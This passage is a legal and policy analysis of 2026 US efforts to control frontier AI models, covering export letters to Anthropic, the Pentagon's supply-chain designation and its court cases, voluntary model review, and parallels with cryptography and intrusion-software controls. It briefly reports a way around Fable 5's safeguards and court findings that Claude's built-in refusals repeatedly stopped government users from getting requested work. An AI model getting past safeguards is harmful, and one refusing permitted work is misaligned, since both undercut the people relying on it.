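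Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items subject to the regulations. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It helps Anthropic only modestly, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power rather than to add a new one.

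Commerce's most promising argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. Commerce could argue that API access amounts to a release if it lets a rival copy much of the model's ability. Harvard Law Review again points to object code, from which engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code. The regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. And because distillation takes so many queries, it might justify a limit on volume, but hardly a licence requirement for a Canadian who asks a dozen questions a day.

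Another possible defence for Anthropic is section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this defence plausible, but it looks doubtful for a closed model because the exemption depends on the public being able to pass the software on freely. The hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 had no way to copy it.

The letter required a licence in each of the following cases, if access to a model counts as an export.

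| User | What the user receives | Probable position under the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer at Anthropic in California, on a temporary visa, who works on the weights | The weights | An export to France, unless weights count as object code |
| A Brazilian student in Ohio who gets Mythos 5 to write part of a controlled hacking tool | Attack code | Arguably an export to Brazil |
| A Canadian lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract | A summary | No export |
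| An American on holiday in Paris who asks Fable 5 for a recipe | A recipe | No export |

### Sanctions law as an alternative

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might have avoided the problem of proving a release. It lets the President block transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury's sanctions office applies the act to services as well as goods, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

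The Berman Amendment bars the President from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", a category meant to protect the exchange of books, films and the like. Export law has no such limit. Text from a chatbot looks like information in the ordinary sense, but the government could reply that the Treasury exempts only material that already exists, whereas Fable 5 composes an answer after the customer asks. On that view, Anthropic's service is closer to consultancy than publishing. The exemption would more plausibly cover the weights of a model that anyone can download.

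The President would also need a suitable emergency. Executive Order 13873 declared one over foreign threats to American communications technology, but it mainly concerns imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. The sanctions office has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Supreme Court's early 2026 decision against the emergency tariffs concerned this same Act, so the government could expect close scrutiny of another new use, even though blocking a service is much closer to the Act's normal purpose than taxing imports.

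IEEPA would work best for an order to stop serving named countries. Such an order would have changed little in June, because Anthropic already blocked access from China.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Legion claims a contractual right to use the model and argues that Lutnick exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argues that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials.

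The argument about statutory powers matters most because section 4821 of Title 50 exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the ordinary rules under which courts review agencies. Legion therefore probably cannot win just by showing that the order was unreasonable. It has to show that Commerce had no power to issue the order, and it has a good chance of doing so because the case for treating API access as an export is weak.

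A judge may never decide the point. No court appears to have ruled by early December 2026, and since Lutnick has withdrawn the order, the government can argue that nothing is left to decide. Legion can reply that he expressly kept the right to reimpose it, and courts are wary of letting a defendant end a case by stopping conduct it remains free to resume.

The timing favours the government even if its legal theory would eventually fail. Lutnick's letter took effect the same evening, and he withdrew it a week after Legion sued. Commerce can obtain much of what it wants from a company in that time.

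### Once the weights are public

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can withdraw weights it has published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that once weights are published, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

Export controls largely stop applying once a developer publishes a model's weights. Section 734.7 excludes published software from the regulations, and the Biden administration's rule on weights exempted models that anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises that rule for exempting most open models. But including them would have achieved little, as a Just Security article on open-source AI argues, because people can pass on public files too easily. The exemptions still have a perverse result, because a developer that keeps its weights private and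 monitors its users is exposed to an is-informed letter, while one that publishes its weights and monitors nobody largely avoids that risk.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are also Chinese. A Chinese company that uploads its own model from China is not exporting anything from the United States. The day after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download and run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the letter, but Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight, so the letter can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release.

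#### Where control is still possible

Commerce has its best chance of stopping a release before an American developer publishes the weights, while they are still private. A public upload would give them to foreigners at once, and by sending an is-informed letter that required a licence for it, Commerce would in effect decide whether the model could be open. The developer would probably rely on the exemption for published software and on the First Amendment, but no court has decided how either applies to unreleased weights.

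The United States can try to hinder a foreign developer's next model through the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. In July 2026, Uren thought the administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026), although S&P Global reported that month that BIS had added nobody since October 2025. A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy American chips and software, but its published models would stay in circulation. Beijing was then considering export limits on open-weight models, which could stop a Chinese release far more directly.

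The government could also control the use of the largest open models through computing power, since they need several expensive chips to run. The Remote Access Security Act could matter more for open models than for closed ones. The export regulations cover advanced chips but not published weights, so under the Act BIS could restrict foreign customers who rent those chips over a network, whatever model they run.

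Opinions differ on how much chip controls achieve. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) finds that they can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Another Just Security article argues that controls on chip-making equipment still impose a real burden. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more pessimistic. They cite the rise of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. This is weak evidence, because customers may choose a model for its price, and nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their makers had been able to buy chips freely. But chip controls do nothing about open models small enough to run on a device the user already owns.

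## Supplier bans and voluntary review as means of pressure

A company that ignores an export order risks prosecution. A government can also get companies to comply without such an order, by refusing to buy from a company that rejects its terms or by asking for early access to a model when the company has reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The Trump administration did both in 2026.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

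Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two statutes when he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. Section 3252 of Title 10 grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Before using either statute, the official must make two written findings: that national security requires shutting the supplier out to lower the supply-chain risk, and that no milder measure would reasonably do. The statutes differ in most other respects.

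| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
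| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
| Who must receive notice | Committees of Congress | The supplier, who can respond before the decision unless the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court, if a partial bar on review does not apply | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

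Section 3252 bars review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. An article in Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar, and the trial court did hear the case.

Neither statute lets an agency order a supplier to do anything. The agency can only stop buying from the supplier and stop its contractors from using the supplier's products in their work for the agency.

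### How Anthropic came to be excluded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations, and the two sides disagreed only about lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

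In February, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act, and the company refused his terms on the 26th. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using its technology.

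Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and an Anthropic executive's questioning of Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record link that questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

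### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 decision. In California it challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks government action until the court decides the case. Her ruling, posted in full as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, opens with the public debate over whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to the Industry Trade Associations' (2026) brief supporting Anthropic.

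Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, again largely for Anthropic. Her main finding of fact was that the company could not do what Michael feared. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it based this heavily on the company's public criticism.

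Lin therefore found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. She also held that the company did not meet the section 3252 definition. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. The record did not show which less intrusive measures Hegseth had considered, and the government admitted procedural errors. Hegseth's ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic had no basis in the statute.

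Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, but Gellis and Masnick note in *supply chain risk* that it got all the relief it had asked for, including a permanent injunction. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier and did not require it to buy Claude.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military user faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The objection has some merit for future models, which Anthropic could train to refuse more requests. It is weaker for the models in use in March, because the limits on weapons and surveillance were only contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

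### The D.C. Circuit's contrary ruling

The court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic had shown evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and thought it mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during an active conflict.

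The panel was divided at the 19 May argument. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Karen Henderson calling the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" and saying she saw no evidence of malice. Judge Gregory Katsas was more concerned about the next model than the current one, because everyone knew the Pentagon would need a replacement within months. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

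On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas and Rao in the majority and Henderson dissenting. Writing for the majority, Katsas noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

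The legal dispute depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read it as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks may be manipulating it so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need new versions of the model and the company would shape each one.

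The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since received the evidence and asked Hegseth to reconsider, which he declined to do on 3 June.

Henderson thought the neighbouring words, such as "sabotage", limited "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude an open refusal written into a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

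The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. But that reading covers almost any safety-trained model. If a company forbade the Pentagon to use its model for attacks on foreign networks and trained the model to refuse them, the Secretary could call those refusals a supply-chain risk under the September ruling, even if the company had disclosed every one of them before the sale. He would still need to make the two written findings and give notice, but a court that defers to him on both findings would seldom stop him.

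#### Speech or contract terms

The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The majority, whose reasoning is reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), concluded that he excluded Anthropic because it had rejected a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept offering it work, and Hegseth acted only when the company rejected the term.

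That timeline is good evidence of what set off the dispute, but it explains less well why the government went so far. A buyer who cannot get the terms it wants can buy elsewhere without a ban at the housing finance agency or on contractors' private business. Lin considered those wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower statute.

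#### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

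For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Wired expects years of appeals over both rulings.

### A threat and an essential supplier

Rozenshtein had pointed out that it is odd to threaten both to exclude a supplier as dangerous and to compel its services as essential. Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon did not believe its own risk finding.

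Later events supported her. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, news reports in the court record said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

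The two threats are easier to reconcile under section 4713 as the D.C. Circuit reads it. The Pentagon could value Claude highly and still object to a supplier that decides what Claude will do. It could end that control either by compelling the supplier to provide the service without restrictions or by replacing Claude with another company's model. This defence does not work for section 3252, which requires an adversary, and it does not explain why Michael called the company hostile.

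Threatening to ban a supplier is a weak way to get a particular model, because a government that carries out the threat loses access to that model. The threat failed in February, when Anthropic gave up the government's business and kept its terms. Such threats are likely to work better when the supplier depends on government contracts and when several companies sell similar models, as they did in February. They would work worst on a company whose cyber model was clearly ahead of all the others, which is when the government would most want the model.

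### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review for models with strong cyber capability. Officials measure a model against a classified benchmark, and a model that scores above the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The developer can then give the government early access for up to 30 days. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

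Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to guess whether its model is covered or ask the government, and a cautious company will probably offer every strong model for review. One argument for this secrecy is that a published threshold would let a developer train a model to score just below it. But the White House is also keeping its wider evaluation framework secret, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treat different companies' models alike.

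Thirty days is a fairly long time for such models. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task they can complete doubles about every five months. If the review runs alongside the company's own safety tests, it may cost the company almost nothing. If the company has to hold back a finished model, it loses a month of sales.

#### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, then released it generally in July. No law required the company to wait.

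The timing suggests that OpenAI considered the risk of an export order as well as the request itself. The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic such an order two weeks earlier, and OpenAI would have known that it could receive a similar letter the same afternoon. The timing does not prove that fear decided the matter, however. Anthropic had voluntarily limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and OpenAI may also have seen good reasons to give defenders access first.

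### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with the President on 29 September, covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

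The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor hired in December may have little to measure a company against until February. Under the June order, officials look at one model before its release, whereas auditors under the accord would look at how a company manages itself. A bad audit would not by itself stop a release, but it could give officials a reason to use one of their other powers.

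### Is this licensing in all but name?

A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts, with a penalty for acting without it. Officials examine frontier models before release when the companies take part in the June order's review. The argument that the United States now licenses these models starts from that fact, but examination alone is not permission, and companies had let government testers try their models before the order existed.

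The next premise is that companies change their plans when officials object. GPT-5.6 is the clearest example, but it is only one release, and a company may follow official advice because it agrees.

The pressure that voluntary review puts on a company depends mostly on whether the company would be penalized for going ahead anyway. Anthropic has faced something close to that threat since 30 June, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the export controls if the company broke its commitments. Other companies have not publicly received such a warning, but they can see that the government has used both an export letter and a supplier ban against one developer, and that an appeals court upheld part of the ban.

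The last step is to treat a likely penalty under another law as equivalent to a penalty for refusing review. In a rough calculation, a hypothetical company expects a new model to earn $100 million a month for a fixed period before rivals overtake it. Holding the model back for 30 days costs the company about $100 million in sales, while an 18-day shutdown, like the one in June, costs about $60 million. If lost sales were all that mattered, the company would do better to release the model, even if a shutdown were certain. It will wait only if it also fears a larger loss, such as from customers leaving permanently or an indefinite ban.

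The counterargument is that companies remain free to refuse, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Anthropic lost military business, but it stayed in operation, won in court in California, and within two months was discussing Mythos with the White House. The supplier ban followed a dispute over contract terms, and the export letter followed a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, so neither punished a company for declining a review.

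The reply is convincing for a company that sells little to the government and could survive suddenly losing its foreign customers, but few frontier developers are in that position. Anthropic made its promises under an explicit threat to restore the controls, so the arrangement was hardly voluntary. For the other developers, the evidence points to strong pressure but not yet to a general requirement to obtain permission.

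In one respect, companies are worse off than they would be under a licensing law. Such a law would normally set criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal, and approval would give the holder some protection. The government reportedly approved Fable 5 before its launch, but this did not protect Anthropic from Lutnick's letter three days later.

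## How governments controlled cryptography and hacking software

From the 1970s, the US government controlled cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, through secrecy orders, licences and voluntary review backed by the threat of an export order. Academics had begun to publish strong new methods, and the NSA feared that its targets would adopt them.

### Secrecy orders and the review of papers

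In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the Office gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. After public protests, the Office rescinded the order in June 1978.

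Carl Nicolai's group received a similar secrecy order for a voice scrambler that worked on telephones and CB radios. According to Time, the device cost about $100, far less than its rivals, and the inventors had already turned down research contracts and consultancies from the NSA. Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) reproduces a passage from an NSA history in which the agency's research and communications-security directorates opposed secrecy because so many similar systems were already public, but the Operations directorate disagreed. The Patent Office lifted the order that October.

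The government could not use secrecy orders to stop researchers who published papers without applying for patents. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote from his home address to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its coming symposium might break arms-export law. The symposium went ahead, though professors presented some students' papers for them. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

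Research grants gave the NSA another way to influence what cryptographers published. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would harm national security, and suggested that both men talk to the agency about funding. The foundation funded both projects itself. Adleman's grant required him to submit potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them.

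A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it in favor of a voluntary system. Researchers could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and were free to ignore the agency's reply. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it resolved those concerns with the authors. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsion. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would reach the public before anyone at the agency had read it.

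### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption exports under the same rules as weapons. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the time needed to try every key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that a 40-bit key was broken in 3.5 hours in January 1997. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years.

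Many companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption in products Americans bought. The Clinton administration wanted that influence over the home market, where it had no power to restrict encryption directly.

Philip Zimmermann's free program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) used 128-bit keys and soon spread around the world. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* recounts that US Customs began investigating PGP's export in 1993, and that prosecutors announced in 1996, without explanation, that they would not bring charges. In 1998 the company that had bought Zimmermann's business arranged for a Swiss firm to develop its own version of PGP from a printed book, which anyone could legally export.

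In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that telephone makers install a government chip called Clipper, which would provide strong encryption but let police decrypt calls. Two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and investigators could obtain both parts with legal authority. A year later the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that users could disable this access and keep the encryption. Each message carried a field that led investigators to the key, but the chip checked that field with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes Blaze's discovery as the final blow to Clipper, which industry and privacy groups already opposed.

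The administration then tried to get the same access through export licences. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. It let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing products with a spare key for investigators, and officials reviewed each company's progress every six months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar deal with Anthropic over Fable 5 in June 2026.

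In 1996, President Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even if comparable foreign products were available. The government thereby rejected the kind of argument that Anthropic made about weaker models in 2026.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It was built around a hash function, which reduces data to a short fingerprint and which anyone could export. Bernstein wanted to publish the program's source code, a set of instructions in English and a paper on the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and dropped that requirement for the paper only after he sued.

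Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and again in 1997 under the Commerce Department's new rules. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her, two to one, in May 1999. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint on speech, and it lacked the safeguards that might have made it constitutional. Officials had no clear criteria, could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the President, and faced no review by a court. Fletcher stressed that much software is not expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was mainly a tool, since most people who obtain it want to run it rather than read it.

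The opinion lasted less than five months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, then sent the case back to Patel when the government changed the rules again. A government lawyer told her that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules, and she dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised to return to court if the government changed its mind.

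The State Department told Philip Karn that it would not control the export of the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code for several encryption methods, but later classed a diskette containing the same code as a munition. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) assumed that the code was speech but upheld the control because the government aimed to limit the use of encryption abroad, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. He refused to second-guess the President on whether the export would do harm, and held that the statute barred him from reviewing the classification. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over the export rules.

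Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic programs. A trial judge found the code too functional to be protected speech. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a judge should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The court added that national security can outweigh the right to share code, and sent the case back to be considered under new export rules.

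*Junger* is the only one of these rulings that still binds other courts, and it binds only federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It would help an AI company publish its training code more than its model weights, because both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights that way. Fletcher's complaints about procedure apply more directly, since Lutnick's withdrawal letter had similar gaps. But a court would treat the letter as a prior restraint only if Anthropic showed that Lutnick was restricting expression.

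### Why the limits fell

In September 1998 the Clinton administration said it would let companies export 56-bit encryption products without a spare key, and a year later it announced an end to most of the remaining limits. Under the Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000), companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

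Jarvis and Martin think the decisive pressure came from companies that feared losing foreign sales. They interviewed only about a dozen people, some of whom had reputations to protect, but other evidence supports them. One 1998 estimate put the cost of the controls to the US economy at $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. A June 1999 survey found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. In the House, 257 members, a majority, sponsored a bill to relax the controls, but five committees rewrote it in conflicting ways and it never passed.

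The 56-bit limit had also lost its technical justification. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

The lawsuits probably mattered less than commercial pressure. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of relaxing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The September 1999 announcement came four months after Fletcher's opinion, which is consistent with that accusation. But companies had been lobbying for years, and Karn had lost in the trial court.

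### Export-grade keys in 2015

The old limits kept doing damage long after 2000. To sell abroad, American companies had built "export-grade" modes into SSL, the protocol that secured web connections. Some used 512-bit public keys, which are weak despite their length because an attacker can solve the underlying mathematical problem instead of trying every key. SSL's successor, TLS, inherited the modes, and many servers still supported them in 2015.

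In March 2015, researchers at Microsoft, the French institute INRIA and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for instance on a shared wireless network, and alters the browser's first message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a key it never requested, but a bug made several common browsers accept it.

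The attacker then has to factor the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. This took about seven and a half hours and cost roughly $100 in rented computing. Many servers kept the same export key until they were restarted, so the attacker could reuse the result on later connections. When the attack was disclosed, about 26% of all servers offering secure web connections were vulnerable.

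Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described another attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It targeted Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers use a large prime number to agree on a shared secret. Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The server's signature did not cover the choice of encryption mode, so an attacker could switch a connection to export grade without the browser detecting the change.

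Most of the computation needed to break such a connection depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computation for that prime, the team could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

A government that orders an AI company to keep a less restricted version of a model would create a risk similar to that of export-grade encryption, because attackers would look for a way to reach that version. However, the company can withdraw it from its own servers in a day, while the export-grade modes remained on servers with millions of different owners.

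### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies to control. Each state then puts the controls into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that repressive governments had used European spyware against dissidents, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covers software that evades or defeats a device's protections to extract data or run an outsider's instructions.

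Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled the systems and software used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. They were trying to restrict companies that sold spyware without restricting everyone who possessed an exploit, but the control on technology could still cover a researcher's explanation of how an exploit works.

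The Commerce Department published its draft rule on 20 May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that could use zero-days. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to the foreign company whose software contained it, or to a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it could need thousands of licences. That autumn HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the controls. Researchers at the contest demonstrated flaws so that manufacturers could fix them.

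After more than 260 public comments, Commerce abandoned the draft, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Commerce issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It requires licences but exempts most exports to most countries. The exemption is narrower for some government customers and does not apply if the exporter knows that the buyer plans to break into systems without permission.

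The United States took eight years to turn the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 listing of intrusion software into a rule that researchers could accept. Shared control lists do little to restrict spyware if the seller's own government approves the sale. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015, despite the listing, and revoked it only a year later.

Recent US decisions on hacking technology have relied on powers other than the intrusion-software controls. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to the spyware maker Intellexa. Lutnick did not rely on the controls when he restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

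### How frontier models compare

| | Encryption software | Intrusion software | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Trivial, even from a printed book | Easy once someone has the files | Hard while the owner guards the weights, easy once they are public |
| Number of producers | Hundreds of companies and individuals | Many companies and independent researchers | A handful at the frontier, more behind it |
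| Cost of production | As little as one programmer's time | From one researcher's time to a company's payroll | Vast computing power and a large specialist staff |
| Defensive value | Its main purpose | High for testing and repair, low for spyware | High, since the same skill finds and fixes flaws |
| Central cut-off | Impossible after release | Sometimes possible if the seller runs part of the service | Possible for API access, impossible for downloaded weights |

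The encryption analogy works best for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, officials cannot recall them, just as they could not recall PGP. A government could still restrict the chips that the largest models need, but restricting hardware was never a realistic way to control PGP because it ran on ordinary home computers.

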